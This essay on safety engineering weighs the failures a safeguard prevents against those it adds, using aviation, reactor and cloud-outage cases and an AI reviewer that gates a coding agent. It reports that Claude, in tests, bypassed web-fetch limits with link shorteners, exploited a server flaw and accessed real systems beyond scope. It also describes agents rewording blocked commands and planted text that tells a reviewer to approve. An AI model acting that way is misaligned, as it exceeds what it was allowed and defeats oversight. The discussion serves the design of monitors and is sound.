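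AWS's customer support site shows why breaking and acting wrongly need separate rows. The site moved to another region, as planned. Its designers had also set it to bypass the account data system if that system's responses failed. But the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail. The limit seems more useful for other safeguards because it reduces the harm from a mistaken action even when nobody predicted the cause.

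### Harm done by testing

Some failures appear only when someone checks whether a safeguard works. The AFTI/F-16 ran a built-in test before every flight, which found four real hardware faults, including one in the circuits that detect a second computer failure. Without the test, nobody would have noticed that fault until the aircraft needed those circuits.

The test also suspended the normal flight controls while it ran, so it needed interlocks to keep it from starting in the air. The only software error it found was one it had caused itself, when a new check for memory errors was triggered by an error the test had planted on purpose. It missed a fault in the analogue backup because engineers had modified the backup without updating the test. The physical damage came from another ground mode, used for reading the computers' memory. Someone started the engine in that mode, the computers failed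 when the power supply switched over, and the canards swung to their limit and hit the nose gear door.

Tests of AI models can affect much more than a gear door. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model Claude did on other people's systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The report covers ordinary internal use as well as tests, so not every case came from a test. Anthropic judges the real-world impact to have been minimal.

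Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The tests also deliberately omitted the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models, as is standard for tests of this kind, so the mistake left the tests without those safeguards or isolation from the internet. The first scan for such incidents, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set in which the model had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident.

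The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

The institute no longer enables internet access by default. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Restricting access is sensible, but it makes the tests less like real use. Mackall concluded that only a test environment very close to real flight could have exposed the AFTI's design faults. An assessor may have to choose between a test that can do harm and one that can miss the fault, and the list should include both risks.

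### The reviewer's failure list

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real counterpart to the reviewer example, an automatic classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The company in the example should first list everything it would add. Besides the reviewer model, that includes the gate that holds each action until an answer arrives, the rule for what happens if none does, the log, any second reviewer and the tests. Supporting parts like these caused most of the damage at NASA and Amazon.

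The company first needs to decide what happens to actions when the reviewer doesn't answer. If the reviewer goes offline for an hour and actions run anyway, about 42,000 of them go unreviewed. On average 0.4 of those will be harmful, compared with 0.04 that would slip through in an hour with the reviewer working. If actions wait instead, the agent stops, and the reviewer comes back to a queue of 42,000. Engineers call the first choice failing open and the second failing closed. Each has a row, and the company can delete the row for the choice it rejects.

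The reviewer can only stop actions, but stopping one halfway through a job can do damage. For example, if the agent takes a website down for maintenance and the reviewer blocks the command to bring it back, the site stays down.

The agent may also respond to a stop by trying again. Claude's use of link shorteners suggests that a capable agent will sometimes look for a way round a restriction. If each rewording of a harmful command gets a new decision, with a 10 per cent chance of approval, the command is more likely than not to have got through by the seventh attempt.

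A second reviewer will sometimes disagree with the first. If their mistakes are unrelated, letting either one stop an action catches 99 per cent of harmful actions but causes about 2,000 false stops a day. Requiring both to object cuts false stops to about one a day but catches only 81 per cent of harmful actions. Their mistakes will probably overlap, especially if both use the same underlying model, so the real figures would lie between the figures above and those for one reviewer.

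The proposal's two percentages cover only two of the rows below, the missed harmful action and the false stop.

| Question | Failure | What follows | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | Reviewer goes offline and actions run anyway | 42,000 unreviewed actions an hour | Pause risky commands, let the rest run |
| Break | Reviewer goes offline and actions wait | Work stops, then a backlog floods the reviewer | Release the backlog slowly |
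| Break | Reviewer reads only the start of a very long command | A harmful ending runs | Stop anything it can't read in full |
| Act wrongly | It passes a harmful action | About 1 a day | Keep backups of the databases |
| Act wrongly | It stops a harmless action | About 1,000 a day | Have a person check a sample of stops |
| Act wrongly | It stops a job halfway | The website stays down | Review linked commands together |
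| Act wrongly | A file contains text telling it to approve | An outsider controls the gate | Plant such text in tests |
| Disagree | Agent and reviewer see different versions of a file | The reviewer judges the wrong thing | Give both the same copy |
| Disagree | Two reviewers give different answers | The job hangs, or the agent picks the lenient one | Fix the rule in advance |
| Disturb | Agent rewords a stopped command until it passes | Harmful command runs | Count retries and call a person |
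| Disturb | A script changes between approval and running | Code runs that nobody reviewed | Check again at the moment of running |
| Disturb | The log keeps passwords from the commands | Thieves have a new target | Remove secrets before logging |
| Disturb | A burst of false stops blocks most of the work | An outage with no other fault | Alert a person when stops far exceed the usual 42 an hour |
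| Test | A planted harmful command reaches a live system | The test wipes the database | Use a disposable copy with no real passwords |
| Test | Someone leaves test mode on | The gate approves everything | Make test mode expire |
| Test | The reviewer changes and its tests don't | New faults pass unnoticed | Update both together |

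## Weighing the failures removed against the failures added

The reviewer's failure list has sixteen rows. To weigh these failures against the ones the reviewer prevents, the company needs to know how often each failure in both groups happens and how much damage it does. Missed actions and false actions usually trade off, because a stricter interlock lets fewer dangerous actions through but also blocks more safe ones. Two airline crashes in the early 1990s illustrate both kinds of failure in the same kind of interlock.

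### Thrust reversers in the air and on the runway

A thrust reverser helps an aircraft slow down after landing by turning part of a jet engine's airflow forwards. On the Boeing 767 it is for ground use only, so an interlock should keep it shut until sensors show that the aircraft has landed.

On 26 May 1991, Lauda Air flight 004 was climbing out of Bangkok when the thrust reverser on its left engine opened at about 24,700 feet. The 767 broke up about half a minute later, and all 223 people aboard died. *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993), by Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee, describes simulations suggesting that the reversed airflow reduced the aircraft's lift by a quarter. In the simulator, Boeing's chief 767 test pilot could recover the aircraft only by applying full opposite controls within four to six seconds.

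Two valves controlled the reverser. An isolation valve let in hydraulic pressure, and a directional valve routed that pressure to open or close the reverser. The interlock kept the isolation valve shut in flight, but another safeguard Boeing had added, auto-restow, could open it. If sensors detected the reverser slipping, auto-restow let in pressure to push it closed again. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Lauda Air Flight NG 004, OE-LAV*, Boeing wanted to avoid the engine shutdowns and diversions that slipping reversers had caused on the 747.

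While auto-restow held the isolation valve open, one more fault, in the directional valve or its wiring, could open the reverser. The investigators never found the fault on the Lauda aircraft. The pilots had spent over four minutes discussing a warning that came on and off, possibly because auto-restow was cycling, but their handbook required no action. Inspections of other 767s found the auto-restow sensors out of adjustment on about 40 per cent of the reversers checked.

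At Warsaw on 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 had the opposite problem. The Airbus A320's computers blocked the thrust reversers until the shock absorbers on both main landing legs had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to reduce its lift, could deploy only if both legs had compressed in the same way or both sets of main wheels were turning at the equivalent of 72 knots.

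The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes a landing in which the pilots came in fast because the control tower had warned of sudden changes in the wind. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along a wet 2,800-metre runway, but the left did not register contact until nine seconds later, with 1,275 metres remaining. Only then did the spoilers and reversers start to work. The wheel brakes followed about four seconds later because they needed the wheels to spin up first. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people aboard died.

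The Main Commission mainly blamed the crew, who had landed with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit when they could still have aborted the landing and tried again. It also listed the design as a contributing factor, and found that the crew had no way to override the lock. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) calculated where the aircraft would have stopped with different logic. Leyman's text puts this point 2,510 metres along the runway, but in the accompanying table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning (the tyres sliding on a film of water). With only the delay removed, the aircraft would have stopped at 2,745 metres, with 55 metres to spare. A slower approach would also have prevented the crash.

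The two investigations led to opposite responses. After Lauda 004, Boeing added a third lock to its reversers. After Warsaw, the Polish commission asked Airbus to look into an emergency override. Each remedy makes sense for the accident that prompted it, but a third lock can stick on landing, and an override can open a reverser in the air. Comparing the death tolls of 223 and 2 isn't enough to decide how strict the interlock should be, because one accident of each kind doesn't show how often either happens or how much harm it usually does.

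### Putting both failures into one sum

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to weigh the two kinds of failure together. Their work grew out of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two protection systems, or *channels*, that can each shut down the reactor. Channel A runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. Channel B is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be *perfect*, meaning that no flaw in its design will ever make it fail.

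A *demand* is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The derivation starts with the chance that both channels miss one:

1. The system misses a demand only if A and B both fail. B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
2. Let PA be the chance that A fails on a demand, and PB the chance that B is imperfect. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design, so if PA and PB are known, it tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The chance of both is therefore PA·PB. Two ordinary channels don't allow this multiplication, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands.
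3. In practice nobody knows PA and PB exactly, and one misunderstanding of what the reactor needs could spoil both channels. Set aside a probability C for shared faults of this kind, and assume that they always make the system fail. The chance of a missed action is then at most C + PA·PB.
4. Multiply by the number of demands a year, d, and the cost of a missed action, c1.
5. Add the false actions. Channel A shuts the reactor down needlessly FA times a year, at a cost of cA each time. Channel B may also be imperfect in this respect, with probability PB2. If it is, it causes FB needless shutdowns a year, at a cost of cB each.

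The total is the paper's equation 18:

risk per year = c1·d·(C + PA·PB) + cA·FA + cB·FB·PB2

With channel A alone, the risk would be c1·d·PA + cA·FA. The false actions of A appear in both expressions and cancel, so adding channel B pays when

c1·d·(PA − C − PA·PB) > cB·FB·PB2.

The left side is the harm from the missed actions that B prevents, and the right side is the harm from the false actions that it causes. The cost of buying and maintaining B would also go on the right.

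The comparison here treats Littlewood and Rushby's upper bounds as estimates. Most of their caution makes B look worse than it is, since they assume that an imperfect B is useless whenever A fails. But rounding up A's failure rate, PA, exaggerates how much B will help, even though rounding up is normally prudent.

### Why a more complex channel can be worse than none

For a worked example, take costs in millions of pounds and the following values:

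| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Demands per year | 0.1 |
| PA | Chance that A fails on a demand | 0.001 |
| C | Chance of a fault shared by both channels | 0.00001 |
| c1 | Cost of a missed action | 1,000 |
| cB | Cost of a false action by B | 5 |
| FB | False actions per year if B is imperfect in that way | 1 |

Littlewood and Rushby consider these values of PA and C plausible, along with a PB of 0.01 for a simple channel. The other numbers are invented. Suppose a simple channel B has a 1 per cent chance of each kind of imperfection, and a complex one has a 10 per cent chance of each. The last row of the next table shows a complex channel that never misses a demand but still has a 10 per cent chance of producing false actions.

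| Channel B | PB | PB2 | Saved per year | Added per year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.05 | +0.048 |
| Complex | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.5 | −0.411 |
| Complex, never misses | 0 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.5 | −0.401 |

The simple channel saves £98,000 a year and costs £50,000. The complex one saves £89,000 a year and costs £500,000, so the plant would be better off with the simple channel alone.

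Complexity reverses the result because it raises the cost of false actions proportionally far more than it reduces the saving. Making B ten times as likely to be imperfect multiplies the cost of false actions by ten but cuts the saving by only 9 per cent, since the channel still has a 90 per cent chance of being free of flaws that make it miss demands. The saving is also limited because B is rarely needed. A demand comes once in ten years and A fails on one in a thousand, so B can help only about once in 10,000 years, although it can cause a false shutdown on any day.

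Designers usually add complexity to catch more cases, but the last row shows that even a channel that never missed anything would save only £1,000 a year more than the simple one. A rise in PB2 from 1 per cent to 1.02 per cent would cancel that extra saving. If both imperfections stay equally likely, B costs more than it saves once the probability of each exceeds about 1.9 per cent.

This conclusion depends on channel A already being reliable. If A failed on one demand in ten, the complex channel would save about £9 million a year, far more than the £500,000 cost of its false shutdowns, although the simple channel would still be the better choice. The less reliable the existing system is, the more false shutdowns a safeguard can cause and still be worth adding.

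### The reviewer's break-even point

Littlewood and Rushby have a similar formula for a monitor that watches a working system, much as the reviewer does. But it also relies on the monitor having a good chance of being perfect, and the company already knows that its reviewer misses one harmful action in ten. Since the company has measured rates for both kinds of mistake, it can directly count the failures the reviewer removes and the failures it adds.

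On an average day, the reviewer prevents 9 harms and makes about 1,000 false stops, so it saves money only if the average harm costs more than about 111 times as much as the average false stop. If a false stop costs £1 in delay, the average harm must cost more than £111. Wiping a customer database would cost far more than that, so the reviewer looks like a good purchase, provided the £1 estimate is right. That estimate should include the time staff spend on alarms.

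The £1 cost of a false stop should also include the rare expensive ones. Suppose one false stop in a thousand, or one a day, leaves a website down at a cost of £10,000. That adds £10 to the average cost of a false stop and raises the break-even harm to about £1,220, eleven times the earlier figure. The company would probably still want the reviewer. Reviewing linked commands together, as proposed in the failure list, might remove most of the added cost.

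The break-even point also moves when the agent improves. If a new version takes 1 harmful action a day instead of 10, the same reviewer prevents 0.9 harms a day and still makes 1,000 false stops, so it is now worth using only if a harm is more than 1,111 times as bad as a false stop. The company should repeat the calculation with each new agent, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

Each extra layer needs its own comparison too. If two reviewers make unrelated mistakes and either reviewer can stop an action, together they would prevent 9.9 harms a day and cause about 2,000 false stops. The pair is worth having if a harm is at least about 200 times as bad as a false stop, which may look acceptable. But the second reviewer prevents only 0.9 of those harms and adds 1,000 false stops, so it is worth adding only if a harm is at least about 1,110 times as bad. That threshold is higher still if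 the two reviewers share blind spots.

### When the inputs are guesses

The reviewer's rates come from a proposal and the reactor's costs are invented, so readers can reasonably question this arithmetic. Real safety assessments have the same problem, sometimes even when they use real data.

Before Lauda 004, airlines had reported more than 100 cases of reversers opening in flight, and no large aircraft had become uncontrollable. The FAA explains that the reversers on older aircraft mostly sat well below or well behind the front edge of the wing, where they did not disturb the air flowing over it. The 767's engines were almost directly in front of the wing, so at high power the reversed air flowed over the top. The certification tests did not reveal this because they used low speeds and an idling engine. Someone assessing auto-restow in 1990 could have assumed that an open reverser would lead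 only to a diverted flight and cited a hundred cases in support, although those cases came from other designs and conditions.

Probabilities of imperfection are even harder to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing them and that they themselves have little idea what values assessors would reach. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that testing helps less than one might hope, because a long run without failures could come from either a perfect program or one that fails extremely rarely. On their most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successful tests would not increase confidence that the program is perfect.

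They propose "quasi-perfection", a more modest standard that tests can give evidence about. It means a failure rate so low that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system that expects about 100 demands in 50 years would have a 99 per cent chance of never failing if its probability of failure on each demand were about 1 in 10,000.

When an input is doubtful, an assessor can find the value at which the decision changes and ask whether the true value could lie beyond it. In the reactor example, the simple channel is no longer worth adding if a false shutdown costs more than £9.8 million, about twice the assumed £5 million, or if demands come less than once in about 20 years. An assessor who isn't sure of these inputs to within a factor of two should treat the decision on the simple channel as open. The case against the complex channel is firmer, because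 a false shutdown would have to cost less than £890,000 to change the answer.

There is also a case for not doing the sum at all. A balance of £48,000 a year looks like a measurement but rests on guesses, which anyone who wants the channel can adjust until it passes. The sum also leaves out every failure that nobody listed. A calculation for the zirconium plates at Fermi 1 would have counted the benefit of holding back molten fuel but not the risk of the plates coming loose. British assessors guard against one form of overconfidence with *claim limits*, commonly refusing to accept a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, however good the calculation looks.

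These are good reasons to distrust the exact balance, but they don't justify skipping the comparison. Someone who installs a safeguard without a calculation has still judged that it removes more harm than it adds, and nobody else can check that judgment. If the inputs are written down, a colleague can object to a specific one. The calculation is most useful for showing which guess the decision depends on and for rejecting proposals that fail on every reasonable guess.

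When the answer is uncertain, making false actions less harmful is often better than trying to estimate them more precisely. If operators could undo a false shutdown in an hour, cB would fall and the channel would look better whatever the true value of PB2. AWS similarly reduces the harm from false actions by limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove.

### When one enormous cost swamps everything else

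Suppose the missed action is a catastrophe, and someone raises its cost, c1, from £1 billion to £1 trillion. The complex channel now saves £89 million a year and still costs £500,000. Almost any addition passes the test at that price, and if the catastrophe has no finite price, every addition with the slightest benefit passes, so the calculation no longer helps anyone choose between them.

The error is leaving cB at £5 million. When the stakes are that high, an assessor has to check whether the safeguard's own false actions could cause the same catastrophe. The simple channel prevents 0.000098 catastrophes a year and causes 0.01 false actions a year, so it makes the catastrophe more likely if more than about 1 in 100 of those false actions leads to it. For the complex channel, the threshold is about 1 in 1,100. Assigning the catastrophe a higher cost can't change these thresholds, because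 it scales the harm prevented and the harm caused equally. The decision can therefore depend on the probability that a false action causes the catastrophe, which most proposals omit.

False actions can also come at the worst time. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. A monitor checked one of the aircraft's electronic links for faulty data, and its designers had decided that a roll rate above 40 degrees a second must be an error. The stalling aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments as they tried to recover.

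On an ordinary flight, a few seconds without displays might have been a nuisance. But extreme readings are most likely in an emergency, so this monitor was most likely to misfire when the pilots most needed their displays. Estimating the average harm from ordinary flights would have given a figure that was far too low. The reviewer could have the same weakness if engineers use the coding agent to fight off an intruder, because revoking hundreds of passwords at once is unusual and a reviewer might well stop it.

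The flight 903 monitor worked as specified, so a low probability of imperfection would not have ruled out this failure. PB and PB2 cover only whether a channel responds correctly to the signal chosen for it, not whether that signal was a good choice. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for this part of the aircraft, and suggest alternatives such as a fault-tolerant electronic link.

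### The low-fuel warning that never reached the pilots

To avoid false alarms, designers may let one part of a system silence another. On 8 February 2005, about 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London, one of an Airbus A340's four engines ran down. A few minutes later a second began to lose power. The tanks feeding both engines were empty, although other tanks still held fuel. The pilots opened valves to share the remaining fuel, the second engine recovered, and they landed at Amsterdam on three engines. AAIB (2005), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, reports no injuries among the 311 people aboard.

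*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007), the Branch's full investigation, found that the main fuel computer had lost its outputs, so it could not move fuel between tanks or warn the crew. It did not hand over to the second fuel computer, possibly because the second was in even worse condition. The crew had to reset both computers before departure, and the second showed a fault again soon after take-off. The pilots tried and failed to reset it, then saw no more fuel warnings until the engine stopped.

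A separate device also measured the fuel and could produce its own low-fuel warning. The flight warning computer ignored that device as long as its logic showed at least one fuel computer still working. Littlewood and Rushby reasonably suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer had more sensors and could measure the level more accurately.

If it is right, the designers made a poor trade-off. A false low-fuel warning would have sent the pilots to a checklist, while a missed one could lead to the engines stopping, so many false warnings for each real one would have been acceptable. The silencing rule also made the backup warning depend on the computers it was meant to back up. The investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to raise the alarm. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report*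 records a wider recommendation that the FAA check whether low-fuel warnings on other large aircraft were independent of the fuel controls.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead of waiting for one to run low. A bad distribution would show up much earlier in the flight and would seldom cause a false alarm. A better signal can reduce both false alarms and missed faults, whereas silencing an alarm reduces false alarms but increases missed faults.

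The company in the reviewer example will face the same temptation with 1,000 false stops a day. Suppose an engineer proposes ignoring the reviewer whenever the coding agent rates its own command as safe. If this removed 900 false stops and lost 3 of the 9 catches, it would be worthwhile only if one missed harm did less damage than 300 false stops. The company could easily lose more than 3 catches, since an agent that wipes a database by mistake probably rated the command as safe. It would do better to show the reviewer what the user asked for, so that the reviewer can tell a routine deletion from a disastrous one.

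## Checking whether layers of protection fail together

The sums for a second reviewer assumed that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and most of what a second reviewer is worth depends on that assumption. For any two safeguards, A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses when A has missed).

If the failures are independent, A's miss doesn't change the chance that B misses too, so the last factor is B's ordinary miss rate. Only then can we multiply the two ordinary rates, as in those sums, where two 10 per cent miss rates gave a joint rate of 1 per cent. If B always misses what A misses, the joint rate is 10 per cent, and the company has paid for a layer that adds no protection.

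Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers of protection that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Testing each layer separately can't show which case applies.

### Identical units and separately written programs

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501 in 1996, tracked its motion with two inertial reference systems that had the same hardware and software. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, recount that a number grew too large for the software to handle, and the active unit shut itself down, as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was destroyed. A spare helps when parts wear out, because two parts rarely wear out at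 the same instant, but both copies of a program contain the same design fault. Neither unit harmed the other, unlike the burning engine in Sagan's example.

A long service record doesn't rule out layers failing together. In 2020, all three primary flight computers on an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it landed at Taipei, and the spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes stopped working too. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had completed more than 8.7 million flight cycles without this problem.

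Having different people write each copy doesn't guarantee that the copies will fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a 1986 experiment. The 27 participants, students at two universities, worked separately to write programs from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, most prominently in the geometry, caused most of these shared failures. Ashmore and colleagues point out that students don't work under the strict process used for aircraft software, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

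Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents' 48 accepted programs produced 429 coincident failures in a million tests, when 115 were expected. Many of the programs contained the same error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

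Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two decent programs can outvote it. About a third of the groups failed at least once, and those averaged roughly 416 failures each. That is very close to the 419 inputs on which programs failed together within each language, so voting seems to have removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

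In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five AI-written programs achieved 44 per cent of the gain they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all five.

### Why separate development isn't enough

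Two layers can share no parts at all and still fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 10 per cent of harmful commands are well disguised, and each reviewer misses 82 per cent of those but only 2 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.068,

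or 6.8 per cent instead of 1. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, credits this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. Buying the second reviewer from another company therefore may not help much. The company needs a second layer that finds different commands hard.

### The beta factor

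Engineers often describe the overlap with a single number. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor, due to Fleming, is still the default model of common-cause failure in industrial standards. It splits the failure rate of each part, λ, into independent failures and failures from causes that disable the whole group:

λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf, and β = λ_ccf / λ.

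If each of two reviewers misses a fraction p of harmful actions, then approximately

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared misses, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. The table applies the formula to reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of 10 harmful actions a day.

| β | Missed by both | Extra harms the second reviewer stops per day |
|---|---|---|
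| 0 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 5.25% | 0.475 |
| 100% | 10% | 0 |

For well-designed redundant equipment, β, the share of failures that have a common cause, is usually between 1 and 10 per cent. AI reviewers that read the same text for the same purpose probably share many more of their misses. If they share half, the pair misses 5.25 per cent of harms, and the second reviewer stops 0.475 more harms a day. It also adds 1,000 false stops a day if none of them coincide with the first reviewer's, or about 500 if half do. To justify adding the second reviewer, the average harm would have to be between about 1,050 and 2,100 times as bad as a false stop.

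Shared failures matter most when the layers are reliable. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 times and β is 10 per cent, they fail together about once in 10,000, 100 times as often as they would if they were independent. With the same β, Dung and Mai's ten layers would all fail about once in 100, no better than two independent layers. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables all ten layers, but a real one might disable only three or four.

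### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 per cent on the other. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33 and 13 per cent of the time. Some agreement above those rates is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

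Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. Hossain and colleagues convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

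n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges ρ was 0.56, so together they provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which limits how much a bigger panel can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single judge, at 71.8 per cent. If the judges had erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

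In Kohli's study, the judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. A third of the items were those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

In Yang's test, the closest match to the reviewer example, AI judges decided whether to block actions proposed by an agent. Two Claude models each missed 10.5 per cent of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The beta-factor formula gives a β of about 46 per cent, so assuming that half the misses are shared looks reasonable. Pairing judges from different companies made little difference.

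Yang also tested a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in a command's text. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the actions and were slightly less accurate than the second judge. But the rules and one of the Claude judges together missed only 1.3 per cent, almost exactly the rate expected if the two failed independently.

This is encouraging, but the result rests on seven joint misses, and Yang says it doesn't establish independence. On a set of risky commands from another research team, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between none and total. Nobody in the study tried to evade the layers, though anyone who knows the rules can write a command that avoids them.

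The rules also missed 52.9 per cent of harmful actions in a set about cloud services, which they weren't written for. If the company added rules this weak, but with misses unrelated to the first reviewer's, the pair would miss about 5.3 per cent, almost the same as two AI reviewers that share half their misses. The rules could do much better on familiar commands, and they cost very little to run, but the company would still need to count their false stops.

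A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much protection it adds to the other layers. When Yang gave the rule layer an extra pack of rules, its miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent (counting actions it referred to a person as misses), but the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges would have let through. The company should therefore run the same harmful examples through all its layers and count the ones that every layer misses. It needs hundreds of examples, because with only 100, joint miss rates of 1 and 5 per cent would produce about one miss and about five, a difference that could easily be luck.

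### Letting any reviewer stop an action, or taking a vote

With three reviewers, the company could let any one of them stop an action, or require two to agree to stop it. In the table, all three have the first reviewer's error rates. In the "half shared" columns, the three reviewers have half of their mistakes of each kind in common.

| Rule | Missed, independent | False stops a day, independent | Missed, half shared | False stops a day, half shared |
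|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Any one of three may stop | 0.1% | 3,000 | 5.0% | 2,000 |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 3 | 5.7% | 500 |

If mistakes are independent, the any-one rule misses far fewer harms than voting does. When half the mistakes are shared, that advantage nearly disappears: each day the any-one rule stops only about 0.07 more harms than voting and makes 1,500 more false stops. Voting also misses fewer harms and makes fewer false stops than a single reviewer, so it looks like the better choice unless a harm is more than about 21,000 times as bad as a false stop.

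However, the table assumes that a shared mistake affects all three reviewers. If it affects only two, they outvote the one that detected the danger, whereas under the any-one rule its objection would stop the action. This happens in practice. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 wrong majority decisions by a panel of ten judges, and removing one cluster of judges with similar errors corrected 104 of those decisions. The company should be wary of a vote in which two of the three reviewers come from the same model family.

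Weak voters can also make a panel less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 per cent correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

### Ensembles of reward models

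In 2023 researchers hoped that combining several reward models would solve a similar problem in training. A model trained against one reward model tends to find answers that score well without being good. If developers use the lowest score from an ensemble, a bad answer scores well only when every member overrates it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported large improvements in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were more cautious in *Helping or Herding?*, finding that ensembles worked better when the members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Even then, the trained model could exploit errors that all the members shared.

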